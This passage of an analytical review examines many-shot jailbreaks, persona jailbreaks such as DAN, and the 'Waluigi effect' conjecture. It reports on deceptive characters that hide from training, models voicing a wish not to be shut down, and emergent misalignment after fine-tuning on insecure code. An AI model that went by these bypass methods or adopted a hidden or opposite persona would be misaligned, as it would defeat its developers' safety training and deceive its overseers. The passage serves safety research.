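where gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on shot i, the quantity that training would use to adjust the weights, and η sets the size of the step. For small steps, the activations shift in the direction that fine-tuning on the same examples would move them.

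Their claimed proof that the prompt is equivalent to fine-tuning is closer to an assumption. They start by defining the activations after the prompt as those of a model that has taken the training step, then work out which way those activations would move. Earlier mathematical work shows that some simplified networks can process examples in a way that resembles training, which makes the idea plausible for real models but doesn't establish it.

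The formula also doesn't explain why more shots make a stronger attack. Dividing by N turns the sum into an average, so 200 similar shots would move the model about as far as ten unless η grew with the number of shots.

A request can cross to the harmless side of the map without getting a harmful answer. The mapped request crossed over completely with 16 shots, but even with 32, the attack on Qwen2.5-7B failed on most HarmBench requests. The map may show that the model no longer treats the request as dangerous, while other safeguards remain in place.

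Even if the comparison to fine-tuning is right, it doesn't show whether the behavior was suppressed, because fine-tuning itself can either bring back an old behavior or teach a new one. A tester would still need to know what the model learned in pre-training.

### Length and attention

Another possibility is that long prompts weaken refusal whatever they contain. Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* by combining 80 harmful requests from HarmBench with long, harmless passages on related subjects. The passages did not answer the requests or show an assistant misbehaving.

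| Model | Request alone | Long harmless context | Many-shot attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.7% | 58.8% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.7% | 42.5% | 22.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23% | 28.8% | 50.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 58% | 54.5% | 12.5% |

On Llama and Qwen, harmless text weakened safety more than harmful examples did, so Shah, Wu and colleagues call length itself a primary cause. But length can't explain the result on Gemini, where harmful examples raised the success rate by 27 points and harmless text by only about six. Mistral refused less often as the context grew but also gave fewer usable harmful answers, probably because the long text made it worse at the task.

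Two other findings from the same experiments count against a pure length effect. Random web code of similar length had much less effect on Llama than text related to the request. With 20,000 tokens of context, attacks worked best when the request came first and generally much less well when it came last. Many-shot prompts put the request last, so the padding effect is a poor explanation for Anil and colleagues' results on Claude 2.0, though it could contribute to them.

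In *Attention Slipping*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2025) suggest a mechanism that could apply to both kinds of prompt. They measured how much attention a model gives the words of the harmful request when it begins its answer, then divided this by the attention those words get without an attack. In a gibberish attack on Gemma 2 9B, the typical ratio fell from about 0.8 to about 0.3 as the attack improved.

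A many-shot prompt would lower this ratio even if it didn't work, because a model divides a fixed total of attention among all the words in its context. The researchers partly controlled for this by replacing some of the context with a meaningless placeholder. As they restored more of the original text, attention to the request fell and the success rate rose in all four models. The amount of text stayed roughly constant, so length alone can't explain the change.

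The fall in attention could have other causes, though. The placeholder may attract less attention than real words, and removing examples also removes evidence about what kind of assistant is speaking. Changing the attention directly would be a better test. Hu, Chen and Ho did this by concentrating it on fewer words, and attacks became less successful. But they point out that the attention could concentrate on the surrounding context instead of the request, in which case the model would write something harmless without addressing the request. Fewer harmful answers therefore don't prove that the model's attention returned to the request.

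Both explanations are compatible with suppression. Long harmless passages contain no harmful behavior to copy, so if they bring out a harmful answer, the model must already have been able to give it. But they also cast doubt on the idea that the prompt changes which character the model is playing. The model may be the same helpful assistant throughout and fail to recognize a request it should refuse. In that case, safety training would have added a check that depends on noticing danger, and the prompt would bypass it without making the assistant any less well-meaning.

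### A comparison that could decide between them

The clearest test would give the same shots to three models with the same design: one pre-trained on data without the harmful behavior, a base model pre-trained on the full data, and that base model after safety training. None of the shots should contain the information needed to answer the final request. Prompts of the same length with harmless filler would measure the effect of length.

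If many-shot prompts revive old behavior, the base model should comply after a few shots and the safety-trained model after many more, while the filtered model should fail no matter how many shots it gets. If the shots teach the behavior, the filtered model should catch up with the base model. If length or lost attention is responsible, filler should work nearly as well as harmful shots on the safety-trained model. It should make little difference to the other two models, which have no trained refusal to weaken.

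Researchers have run parts of this comparison. Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training and found a lower fitted prior for harmful behavior afterward, but they did not include a filtered model. Kim and colleagues compared the same two versions while also varying the content of the shots. The base model was more vulnerable to harmful exchanges than to harmless ones. Post-training made the model more resistant to harmful exchanges but more vulnerable to harmless ones.

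The results with harmful exchanges fit the revival explanation, but new learning could also produce them. The greater vulnerability to harmless text suggests a separate effect that appears only once a model has learned to refuse. Post-training also makes models better at following instructions like the unrestricted-role prompt used in this comparison, which could account for some of the change.

O'Brien and colleagues filtered weapons-related biology out of their models' training data, but the models could still use such facts when a passage in the prompt supplied them. So if the examples in a many-shot prompt contain the answer to the final request, the model's answer isn't evidence that the prompt revived old behavior.

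Those tests measured knowledge with multiple-choice and similar questions, and the researchers skipped the usual training that turns a base model into a chatbot. They didn't test whether hundreds of examples on other topics would make a filtered model willing to help. Given such examples, the model would probably try to help with requests that depend on specialized knowledge but get the answers wrong. A judge that counted any compliance as success would report this as new learning, while one that checked the facts would report failure.

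Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) come closer to filtering behavior in *Safety Pretraining*. They used a classifier to filter 600 billion tokens of pre-training data, and their full method reduced the success rate of attacks from 38.8% to 8.4%. But the method also added rewritten versions of harmful web pages, dialogues in which an assistant refuses, and labels for unsafe text, so the models learned about harmful subjects and were trained to refuse. The improvement shows that pre-training can make models safer, but not that the behavior was missing.

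Simple bad behavior may be impossible to filter out in the way the comparison requires. O'Brien and colleagues report that models trained on data filtered for toxic text were more open to few-shot attacks. If filtering had removed the behavior and the prompts worked by reviving it, these models should have been less open to them. Some toxic text may have slipped through, or the models may have had less experience telling it apart from normal text. A few examples may also be enough for a model to build an insult from ordinary knowledge of language and people. In that case the prompt would neither restore a complete old behavior nor teach one from nothing, and a filter could prevent it only by also removing the knowledge a model needs to recognize rudeness.

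## The Waluigi effect: why training a character might make its opposite easy to summon

If safety training merely suppresses a behavior, the behavior survives, but it may still be much harder to bring out than it was in the base model. In the online essay *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (March 2023), Cleo Nardo made the bolder conjecture that after a developer trains a language model to have a desirable property, it becomes *easier* to get the exact opposite out of it.

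The name comes from Nintendo's Mario games, in which the hero Luigi has a villainous counterpart called Waluigi. Nardo uses *luigi* for the well-behaved character that a developer wants and *waluigi* for its opposite.

The essay's main example is a prompt for a chatbot that dislikes croissants. In a short sample conversation, Alice tells Bob that he hates croissants and loves bacon and eggs, and Bob agrees with patriotic enthusiasm. The model then writes Bob's replies to a user. Bob may really hate croissants, which would make him a luigi. But a reader who found this conversation in a novel might suspect that Bob lives under a dictatorship that controls what people eat for breakfast and is hiding his true tastes, which would make him a waluigi. Drawing on simulator theory, Nardo argues that the model treats both characters as possible and that its output is a mixture of the two.

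This example involves no training, although the conjecture is about training. Nardo treats fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and prompt writing as different ways of pushing a model toward a character, but some of the arguments for the conjecture are much stronger for prompts than for training.

The essay also claims that chatbots tend to turn into the waluigi during long conversations and stay that way, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback fails to remove deceptive waluigis and may make chatbots worse. Both claims could be false even if the Waluigi effect is real. For example, a model might turn into its opposite only when given the right prompt.

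### What "easier" means

The weak reading of the conjecture is that training a good character makes its opposite easier to specify, because a prompt can then describe the bad character in fewer words. This matters mostly for deliberate misuse. The strong reading is that training makes the opposite more likely to appear unprompted, which would affect ordinary users too.

To elicit the opposite character from a trained model, an attacker has to describe it and also overcome the training against it. Training could therefore shorten the description needed and still make the attack harder overall.

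Later definitions changed the claim. LessWrong's wiki entry *Waluigi Effect* (2023) defines the effect as the ease with which a prompt can switch a model to a diametrically opposite personality, and counts most jailbreaks, including DAN, as examples. This definition doesn't compare the model with itself before training, so almost any successful persona jailbreak would confirm the effect.

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) returns to the claim that the opposite becomes easier to elicit, but says only that this *can* happen, so a single case would be enough to make it true. It proposes a mathematical mechanism in which a model's output combines the outputs of several personas, and the personas change when training constrains the combined output.

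It also calls the effect an empirical phenomenon, citing Shah and colleagues' work on persona prompts among other sources. However, Shah and colleagues tested only models that had already been through post-training, so while their results show that role-play can defeat safety training, they don't show that training made the role-play more effective.

### Rules and their violations

One of Nardo's three arguments is that rules usually appear in places where people break them. It has these premises:

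1. Text that contains a rule often contains violations of it too.
2. A language model learns this pattern and extends it to rules it hasn't seen before.
3. Training or prompting a model to follow a rule affects it much as reading the rule would.

If all three are true, teaching a model a rule makes it predict violations. Nardo gives the example of a forum that forbids discussion of pink elephants. Most readers would guess that its users tend to discuss them.

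The conclusion holds only if a rule makes a violation more likely than in similar text without the rule, so finding rules near violations isn't enough to support it. A rule is evidence that somebody wanted to do the forbidden thing, but it also discourages people from doing it, and either effect can be larger.

Suppose that one forum in 10,000 discusses pink elephants if it has no rule against them, compared with one in ten if it does. Seeing the rule then makes the discussion a thousand times more likely. But suppose that 60% of threads contain swearing on forums that allow it and 20% on forums that forbid it. People still break the rule against swearing, but seeing that rule should lower a reader's estimate of how much swearing there is. (All these figures are invented.)

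Harmful requests are probably more like the swearing case. When a user asks a chatbot for help with fraud, the request already shows that somebody wants it, so a rule against helping adds little evidence of that. The rule still indicates how the assistant should reply.

The argument is more convincing at the start of a story, when the rule or strong opinion is the only evidence the reader has. A commenter on Nardo's essay pointed to the children's book *Green Eggs and Ham*, whose main character insists that he hates the dish until he tries it. If an author stresses how much a character hates something, a change of heart is a natural plot.

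The third premise is plausible for prompts, because a model can respond to a rule in a system prompt as it would to a rule in any other document. In purported screenshots from February 2023, described on LessWrong, a user asked the Bing chatbot for a story about itself, and it wrote about a chatbot that wanted to be free of its rules. The rules in Bing's own instructions may have suggested the plot, but the request for a story could also explain it, since stories need conflict.

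A prompt that forbids something has to name it, so its wording can resemble that of a prompt with the opposite meaning. This resemblance could explain why Dubiński and colleagues' models misbehaved after prompts that meant the opposite of the training prompt, even if the models had not learned that rules tend to be broken.

Safety training typically relies on examples of refusals instead of a written rule, and each example is evidence that the assistant follows the rule. Another commenter on the essay compared reinforcement learning from human feedback to adding a new genre to the training text, in which users often ask for something forbidden and the assistant declines. On this view, a jailbreak makes the conversation look like a different genre, such as an adventure story, and it can work even if the model never represented the assistant as secretly rebellious.

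The argument from rules therefore somewhat supports the strong reading, but mainly when a prompt forbids something otherwise unusual. It gives little reason to think that training a model on refusals makes violations more likely.

### Counting the bits

In Nardo's second argument, a character is a list of traits, each with a number for its direction and strength. The essay's rough profile of ChatGPT is +0.8 for politeness, +0.3 for intelligence, −0.2 for deceit and −0.7 for racism. Defining the traits takes far more information than specifying their signs. Once training has supplied the definitions, a prompt only has to change the signs to produce the opposite character.

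A toy case shows how much this could save. Suppose a character has ten traits from a list of 1,024, each with a plus or minus sign. One *bit* is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so picking a trait from the list takes 10 bits and giving its sign takes one more. A complete character takes 110 bits. (A more efficient code that ignored the order of the traits would need about 88.)

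Once training has specified one character, we can count the bits needed to specify another. A plain code uses one bit to record whether the traits stay the same, then lists all ten signs. A code with shortcuts first chooses one of three commands: reverse everything, reverse one trait, or start again. That choice takes log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, and picking the trait to reverse takes another log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

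| New character | Bits, plain code | Bits, code with shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Full opposite | 11 | 1.6 |
| One trait reversed | 11 | 4.9 |
| Unrelated character | 111 | 111.6 |

With either code, knowing the first character shortens the description of its full opposite by about 100 bits. This is good support for the weak reading in the toy case. But a character with one trait reversed also takes few extra bits to describe, and with the plain code it takes exactly as many as the full opposite. The full opposite is special only if there is a short way to say "reverse everything", such as the English phrase "evil twin".

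A character with one trait reversed is usually more useful to an attacker than a complete opposite. If we reversed every trait in the essay's profile, ChatGPT would become rude, racist and deceitful, but also stupid. A criminal would do better with a polite, intelligent assistant that differed only in being less likely to refuse. One commenter described DAN much like this, as ChatGPT with less filtering, still friendly and informative. Training an assistant to be capable may well make a capable, harmful assistant easier to specify, but that character is nearly the same as the original, not its opposite.

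The toy case also exaggerates the reduction, because it assumes that every character initially takes a lot of information to describe. A base model has already learned about many characters and traits from its training text. Another commenter on the essay objected that the amount of information a character needs always depends on the code, which for a language model is language.

The commenter's example was a four-token prompt for a conversation with Captain Picard of *Star Trek*, in which two tokens identify Picard. Asking for an evil Picard takes one more token. The token that sets his moral direction is then a third of the character's description, which is not negligible. In another of the commenter's examples, describing the character's moral direction arguably took more tokens than describing the traits. One word is enough to ask for something as simple as rudeness, so training can do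 very little to shorten the prompt.

Nardo partly anticipates this objection by suggesting a different measure, *semiotic complexity*, which is −log₂ of the probability the model gives to a character. But under that measure, low complexity means high probability by definition. If the toy bit counts were semiotic complexities, a full opposite at 1.6 bits would appear a third of the time, and one at 11 bits about once in 2,000 tries. We would have to measure how often a real chat model becomes its opposite, because we couldn't infer it from the fact that a sign takes less information than a trait. The argument therefore doesn't support the strong reading.

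The extra evidence needed to overcome training can also cancel any reduction in the bits needed to specify the opposite. Suppose training makes the opposite a million times less likely, so a prompt has to supply about 20 extra bits of evidence. In the toy case with shortcuts, the total needed to bring out the full opposite would still fall, from 110 bits to about 22. But if the trait is rudeness, and the base model was rude in one reply out of eight, bringing it out took 3 bits before training and would take more than 20 afterward.

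With these invented numbers, the literal conjecture holds for elaborate characters but not for simple traits. Much of what safety training is meant to prevent, such as insults, is simple in this sense.

### Whether a character has an exact opposite

In the toy case, every trait has a plus and a minus, but a real trait can have several opposites or no obvious one. The opposite of a doctor could be a patient, a quack or a poisoner, depending on which feature of doctors we reverse. "Always answers in French" has no obvious opposite other than not doing so.

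The property that matters most for jailbreaks, refusing harmful requests while granting harmless ones, has the same problem. The exact opposite of a good assistant would grant harmful requests and refuse harmless ones, which is probably not what anyone writing a jailbreak wants. A looser phrase such as "what people would naturally think of as the opposite" is easier to apply, but two researchers using it could test the same model for different opposites and reach different conclusions.

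It is also easy to confuse the opposite of a trait with its absence. In a discussion of how training might create a waluigi, one commenter on the essay pointed out that incompetence is the absence of competence, not its opposite. On a scale where skill at doing good is positive, incompetence is zero and only skill at doing harm is negative.

The same distinction applies to jailbreaks. If a prompt makes a polite chatbot as rude as its base model sometimes was, the effect of training has disappeared, as we would expect if the rudeness had been suppressed. A full waluigi would have to be ruder than the base model and actively hostile in the situations where training had made it polite.

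On Lu and colleagues' map of characters, the angel and the demon are about equally far from the Assistant, which suggests that moving away from the Assistant doesn't lead to one opposite. A prompt might still specify an opposite in some other way, but the map makes it hard to say which character would count as *the* waluigi.

### Heroes and villains

The remaining argument is based on story plots, most of which have an antagonist whose traits are often the reverse of the protagonist's. In *101 Dalmatians*, Roger and Anita are kind and love dogs, while the villain, Cruella de Vil, is cruel and wants to kill dogs for their fur. A reader who has met the couple can guess what sort of enemy they will have, and a language model trained on many stories can too. Nardo therefore concludes that specifying a luigi will invariably summon a waluigi.

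But Cruella is a separate character. Meeting Roger makes her more likely to appear in the story, but doesn't make Roger more likely to turn into her. If the model is writing a whole novel, the argument gives a reason to expect a villain somewhere in it. In a chat, the model writes only the assistant's part, so if the assistant is the hero, the villain would most naturally be the user.

The story argument could even count against the conjecture. One commenter on the essay noted that if a waluigi enters the story and the chatbot opposes it, the chatbot becomes much less likely to turn into a waluigi, since the story already has a villain.

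The strong reading needs a different kind of plot, in which the hero turns out to have been a villain from the beginning. LessWrong lists this trope, "Evil All Along", as one of the causes of the effect. The twist is familiar and does make the hero and the villain the same character, but we can infer little about how common it is from the fact that many stories contain a villain. The model would also have to treat an ordinary request for help as the opening of such a story.

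Another commenter objected that real conversations don't follow the plots of novels, so a model that treats a chat as a forum thread should assign waluigis a lower probability. Nardo accepted that a prompt can make forum-like text more likely, but replied that real forums also contain waluigis, though less cartoonish ones, and that an attacker can make any chat look like fiction. The point about attackers is a reasonable explanation of why fictional jailbreaks work, but it doesn't support the strong reading, which predicts that the model will switch without an attacker supplying the story.

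The argument modestly supports the weak reading. If heroes and villains often appear together as opposites, a detailed description of a hero may help a model write the matching villain when a prompt asks for one. Even then, most of the help would come from stories in the pre-training data.

### Comparing the model before and after training

Several readers doubted that training had made bad behavior easier to elicit. One commenter called this a bizarre way to describe ChatGPT. The commenter argued that OpenAI had trained it to be nice, which made mean replies harder to get but not impossible, and that each success attracted attention because it was unusual. We would expect just as many alarming screenshots under either explanation, so the screenshots aren't evidence for one over the other.

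Another reader defended the weak reading, arguing that a friendly model has to know which behaviors are unfriendly to avoid them. A skeptic replied that the model probably knew this already, because fine-tuning is far shorter than pre-training and may only steer the model toward something it has already learned. The skeptic also doubted that training on answers with more or less of a good property could make a model more inclined to give answers with the opposite property if the training contained no such answers. An exception might be training that includes conversations in which testers deliberately provoke the model.

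The same skeptic warned against confusing the Waluigi effect with improvements in ability. A more capable model can follow subtler prompts, including strange jailbreaks that a weaker one can't. If a new chatbot plays villains better than an older one, it could just be better at playing characters. Researchers could avoid this problem by comparing a base model with the chat model made from it. But post-training also makes a model better at following instructions, so they would need to check that the chat model hadn't improved just as much at playing characters unrelated to the trained one.

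Commenters proposed versions of this test soon after the essay appeared. One asked whether a model trained with human feedback shows more waluigi-like behavior than the raw model, and the skeptic suggested that Nardo register predictions in advance and test a range of base and fine-tuned models blind. To confirm the weak reading, a test would have to show that the trained model needs less prompting than the base model to produce the opposite character, while the strong reading would also require the trained model to produce that character more often without being prompted to.

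The three arguments lead to different predictions, although Nardo describes them as one explanation put in three ways. If a new model were trained without fiction, an effect that depends on heroes and villains should be much weaker. An effect that depends on rules should weaken only partly, because rules also appear in forums and laws. An effect that depends on how easy it is to change a sign should largely remain.

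Researchers could also train a model to have a harmless preference, such as disliking croissants. If the effect occurs because a trait's sign is simple to reverse, prompting the model to love croissants should become easier too. If it comes from stories about good and evil, the effect should be much weaker for croissants than for honesty or kindness.

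## Do conversations collapse into the opposite character?

Even if training doesn't make the opposite character easier to summon, that character might still appear on its own. In *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, Nardo tentatively conjectures that a chatbot will turn into this character, a "waluigi", if the conversation goes on long enough, and will then stay one.

The argument relies on an asymmetry between the two characters. If Bob really hates croissants, he will never praise them, so a single line praising croissants rules out the luigi. But a Bob who only pretends to hate croissants says the same things as a Bob who means it, so no line can rule out the waluigi. Nardo infers that every line carries some risk of a collapse into the waluigi, that nothing can cause a collapse the other way, and that the conversation therefore eventually ends up with the waluigi.

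### A two-letter model

One commenter replied with a small counterexample. Suppose a luigi always says A, while a waluigi says A or B with equal chance, and the model starts by giving each character a probability of 50%. A luigi is twice as likely as a waluigi to say A, so every A doubles the odds in favor of the luigi. The chance of a B therefore keeps falling:

| Lines so far, all A | Probability of the waluigi | Chance that the next line is B |
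|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 4 |
| 1 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 6 |
| 2 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 10 |
| 5 | 1 in 33 | 1 in 66 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,025 | 1 in 2,050 |

The chance of a B shrinks so quickly that the total chance of ever seeing one is only 50%, the same as if the model had flipped a coin at the start to choose a character and then stuck with it. If the chance stayed at one in four, a B would be certain to come eventually.

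One B takes the waluigi's probability to 100%, and no number of As can take it to zero. But good lines still count as evidence, and together they can make a collapse very unlikely. Another commenter argued similarly that fiction writers who plan a twist usually leave clues, so a long stretch of text without any is a reason to expect no twist.

Nardo accepted that the commenter might be right about the mathematics but suggested that training would already have eliminated waluigis who slip half the time, leaving only those who hide well. Better hiding would slow the shift in the odds without changing the total chance of a B. If the waluigi says B only once in 100 lines, it takes about 69 As to double the odds in favor of the luigi, but with perfect memory the chance of ever seeing a B is still 50%.

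### What a model forgets

The counterexample assumes that the whole conversation stays in the model's context. Several commenters defended the conjecture by pointing out that context windows are limited in practice.

Suppose the model's context window holds only the last ten lines. However long the chatbot has behaved well, the window contains at most ten As as evidence, so the waluigi's probability never falls below 1 in 1,025. Each new line then has at least a 1 in 2,050 chance of being B. If the waluigi, once exposed, says B forever, the window fills with Bs and the luigi can't return. With this limit, the switch is certain to happen eventually. Once the window is full of As, it takes an average of 2,050 more lines.

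Nardo made a version of this argument in *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)* (2023). A model that drops the oldest token whenever it adds a new one is a *Markov chain*, a process whose next state depends only on its current state. In Nardo's example, the waluigi hides until an unfriendly token appears in the window, then produces only unfriendly tokens. The process ends with a window full of unfriendly tokens, whatever text it starts from.

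How long this takes depends on the size of the window and on how well the waluigi hides. At about 50 tokens per line, the 4,000-token windows of early 2023 held 80 lines, and a million-token window holds 20,000. The next table extends the two-letter model to these sizes and gives the average number of further lines before the first B, starting from a window full of As.

| Chance that a hidden waluigi says B on a given line | 10-line window | 80-line window | 20,000-line window |
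|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2,050 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | about 10^6,021 |
| 1 in 100 | 211 | 323 | about 2 × 10^89 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 222,000 |

A long context window helps enormously against a waluigi that slips often. It barely affects one that slips very rarely, but that character takes hundreds of thousands of lines to slip anyway. For a long window, even the worst slip rate gives an average wait, counted from when the window fills, of about 3.6 times the window's length. With a million-token window, that is about 3.6 million tokens.

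Forgetting therefore can't explain a collapse in an ordinary chat, which ends long before the window is full. It could matter for a system that runs without interruption for weeks, if the software deletes the oldest text. But many systems keep the developer's instructions in the window permanently. One reader of Nardo's follow-up pointed out that good behavior can be stable too if the process never deletes a token that guarantees it. Real instructions don't guarantee good behavior, but they keep evidence for the luigi in the window.

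The reply also holds only if the switch to a waluigi is permanent. Another reader objected that a language model gives every possible token some probability, so a waluigi can always turn back into a luigi. In the ten-line example, if an exposed waluigi had even a 1% chance per line of reverting to a luigi, the chatbot would be a waluigi only about 5% of the time in the long run.

### Other places a conversation can end

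Nardo later withdrew the claim that the switch is inevitable, because a conversation can get stuck in other ways. A model that has filled its context window with "the dog and the dog and the dog" will probably keep repeating it forever. In mathematics, an *absorbing* set is a set of states that a process can't leave. Nardo uses the term loosely for sets that a model is unlikely to leave. *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)* states that waluigis are neither the only absorbing sets nor the most likely ones.

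This concession removes most of the original conjecture. If a model falls into repetition nine times as often as it turns into a waluigi, and never leaves either state, only one conversation in ten will end with a waluigi.

Anthropic has since reported that Claude Opus 4 sometimes drifted into blissful spiritual language, especially when two copies of it talked to each other. In automated tests that gave it specific tasks, some of them harmful, it entered this state within 50 turns in about 13% of conversations. Anthropic had seen no other comparable state. Long conversations can evidently pull a model toward a particular manner, but this one wasn't the opposite of a helpful assistant's.

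### Whether one bad line settles the matter

The conjecture also assumes that a luigi would never produce a bad line. Commenters pointed to fictional characters who seem bad but turn out to be good, such as Captain Renault in *Casablanca*, and to villains who reform. Nardo agreed that some luigis might only be pretending to have gone bad, but guessed that the model gives them little weight. Nardo added that such a double agent would still reveal forbidden information to keep up the act. That is a fair point about misuse, but it doesn't show that a chatbot will stay in the bad character.

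In March 2023, a commenter tried one of Nardo's fictional jailbreaks on ChatGPT. Within the story, the model gave some help with a minor crime, but warned in the same reply that this was illegal. When the commenter continued the story and asked for something else forbidden, the model refused. Nardo blamed the second prompt, which repeated a plot device and so no longer read like real fan fiction. That may be right, but it would mean that the model's first lapse hadn't locked it into the opposite character, since the next prompt still had to be convincing.

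The many-shot experiments provide much better evidence because they present invented replies to the model as its own, although nobody designed them to test this conjecture. In these experiments, the effect of bad lines builds up gradually, and a single one is not enough. Claude 2.0 almost never complied with a malicious request even after four harmful exchanges.

Harmless examples can also offset harmful ones, as Zhang, Mistry and colleagues found when they mixed the two. The harmless examples couldn't have made a difference if the first harmful one had permanently eliminated the luigi.

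Lu and colleagues' measurements of persona drift suggest the same thing, since a model's position depended mostly on the user's latest message. Qwen also recovered after playing a corrupt broker, but that is only one conversation. It would be more useful to know how often models recover after an unscripted bad turn.

### The evidence from Sydney

Nardo's only observations supporting the conjecture came from Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known internally as Sydney. In a list of transcripts from February 2023, the chatbot repeatedly turned from polite to rude or rebellious and never became polite again. One of the transcripts began with a question about when the film *Avatar* was showing. Nardo argues that we should see this one-way change if polite characters are always polite and rude ones are only sometimes rude.

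The transcripts are a poor sample for this purpose. Their compiler chose cases in which the chatbot behaved in ways Microsoft presumably didn't want, and a critic noted that hostile replies seemed heavily overrepresented compared with more common faults, such as invented sources. Users also had little reason to publish a conversation in which the chatbot was briefly rude and then recovered. Without a count of all the conversations that contained a rude reply, we can't tell how many ended well.

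Other failures from the same weeks don't suggest an opposite character. Fortune (2023) reported that the chatbot wrongly answered basic questions about the current year, made mistakes in financial calculations and described future events in the past tense.

Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* (2023), a statement on the first week of public testing, explains the change in long conversations differently. In sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies with the wrong tone. Microsoft believed that long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering, and that it sometimes copied the user's tone.

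Microsoft had an interest in making the problem sound minor, but its explanation fits the transcripts about as well as Nardo's does. Someone arguing with a rude chatbot usually keeps arguing, so a model that copies the user's tone would stay rude too. If the user becomes friendly, though, a model that copies tone should recover, while a permanent waluigi shouldn't. The repetition Microsoft describes also resembles the other absorbing sets in Nardo's follow-up.

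Sydney's training history is uncertain as well. Some observers inferred from its behavior that Microsoft had fine-tuned an early version of GPT-4 on sample conversations and skipped reinforcement learning from human feedback. The press reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft to train the model more, which is consistent with this inference, but a later magazine account says the training did include human feedback. If Microsoft skipped that step, Sydney's behavior may show only what happens when a developer trains a capable model too little.

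### Whether reinforcement learning keeps the bad character

The uncertainty about Sydney matters for Nardo's third claim, that reinforcement learning from human feedback fails to remove deceptive waluigis and may make chatbots worse. The main argument is that a waluigi who knows people are watching will give the approved answers, so training that rewards those answers favors the waluigi as well as the luigi.

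A commenter objected that the same could be said of any character who behaves well during training. A character who acts like a luigi and later starts ranting about toaster ovens would also earn good scores, but nobody expects training to produce that character. If a hidden character never affects the model's answers during training, no reward can strengthen it relative to an ordinary luigi.

Nardo replied with an analogy in which training kills some of a thousand characters for behaving badly, and the rest notice and learn to deceive. The commenter answered that training doesn't work this way. Another pointed out that training gradually adjusts a single model, which doesn't contain separate characters who could watch one another die.

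The objection shows that training needn't strengthen the waluigi relative to the luigi, but not that training removes it. One commenter imagined a model that gives equal weight to a luigi, a hidden waluigi and an openly bad character. If training eliminates only the openly bad character, the luigi and the waluigi each rise from one third to one half, so the waluigi becomes more likely even though the odds between the two don't change.

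How long a waluigi could survive training depends on how often it slips. If we treat each good training answer as evidence, 1,000 of them reduce the odds of a character that slips once in 100 answers by a factor of about 23,000. The odds of a character that slips once in a million answers barely fall, but users would also rarely see it slip. A waluigi is likely to survive training and cause trouble afterward only if it slips in response to something that is common in use and missing from training.

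One commenter suggested how a network could come to contain such a character without intending to deceive. Suppose that good behavior depends on an internal quantity that is always positive during training, and that a negative value would produce the opposite behavior. Training would strengthen this connection without ever testing negative values, and an unusual prompt could later make the quantity negative. The commenter had found neurons in a small version of GPT-2 that normally took only slightly negative values but turned positive with the right prompt. This establishes that a prompt can flip the sign of an internal value, but the commenter hadn't found the whole mechanism in a model trained with human feedback.

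Nardo also cites experiments by Perez and colleagues (2022). According to the summary quoted in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, language models expressed tendencies such as a wish not to be shut down and a willingness to coordinate with other AIs, and most of these tendencies generally grew with model size and more reinforcement learning. In the comments, Nardo described this as experimental proof that this training makes characters more deceptive.

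The quoted summary describes several of the tendencies as possible prerequisites for deception, but it doesn't list deception itself. Nardo's argument is also about characters that conceal their aims from the people scoring them, and a model that openly says it doesn't want to be shut down isn't concealing anything. The results are some evidence that this training can increase unwanted traits in the Assistant. That is a different worry, because if the trained character itself has the trait, no opposite character is needed to explain it.

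The last piece of evidence is a remark by janus, who wrote *Simulators*, that reinforcement learning makes models more likely to get stuck in attractor states. Nardo wasn't sure that this was the same phenomenon, and a commenter noted that the models janus had documented weren't trained with human feedback. Nardo still concluded that if the theory is correct, training with human feedback is "irreparably inadequate" for alignment and probably makes a catastrophe more likely. The argument about hidden characters is a reason not to treat good training scores as proof of good behavior elsewhere, but it doesn't support Nardo's stronger conclusion.

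## Experiments that bear on the Waluigi effect

A direct test of the conjecture in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* would compare how much prompting a model needs before and after training to produce the opposite character. Both versions would need the same prompts. A base model doesn't reliably follow instructions, so the prompts would have to be text that either version can continue, such as the start of a dialogue. They could range from a faint hint of the opposite character to a full description.

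A second set of prompts could ask for an unrelated bad character that takes about as many words to describe. Both sets would have to overcome the training, but only the opposite character should have become easier to specify. Another essay, *thoughts on the waluigi effect*, makes the same distinction.

No published study appears to have made this comparison. In the closest experiments, researchers train a model to misbehave in one narrow way and look at what kind of character appears.

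### Emergent misalignment and the toxic persona

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives the rates as 20% of answers on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 preregistered questions. When the training requests said that the insecure code was for a security course, most of this misbehavior disappeared. The code was nearly identical, so the model must have learned from what the code implied about whoever wrote it.

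*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models. The models learned to write insecure code first and became misaligned later in training. In Nadaf's own runs, Qwen2.5-14B gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on the security-course version, the reverse of the original result.

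OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* describes a search for what bad fine-tuning changes inside a model. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to break GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million features and compared each feature's average activity before and after fine-tuning. They then steered the model with each of the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most to see which affected its behavior. The feature with the strongest effect responds to toxic speech by morally questionable characters in ordinary text, so they named it the *toxic persona* feature. Activating it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. Suppressing it in the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment. The feature also responds strongly to jailbreaks that assign the model a persona.

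These findings are consistent with the idea that the language model could already play a villain, as in the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues. Activating that character is an easy way to fit the bad examples, and it also brings out the character's other habits.

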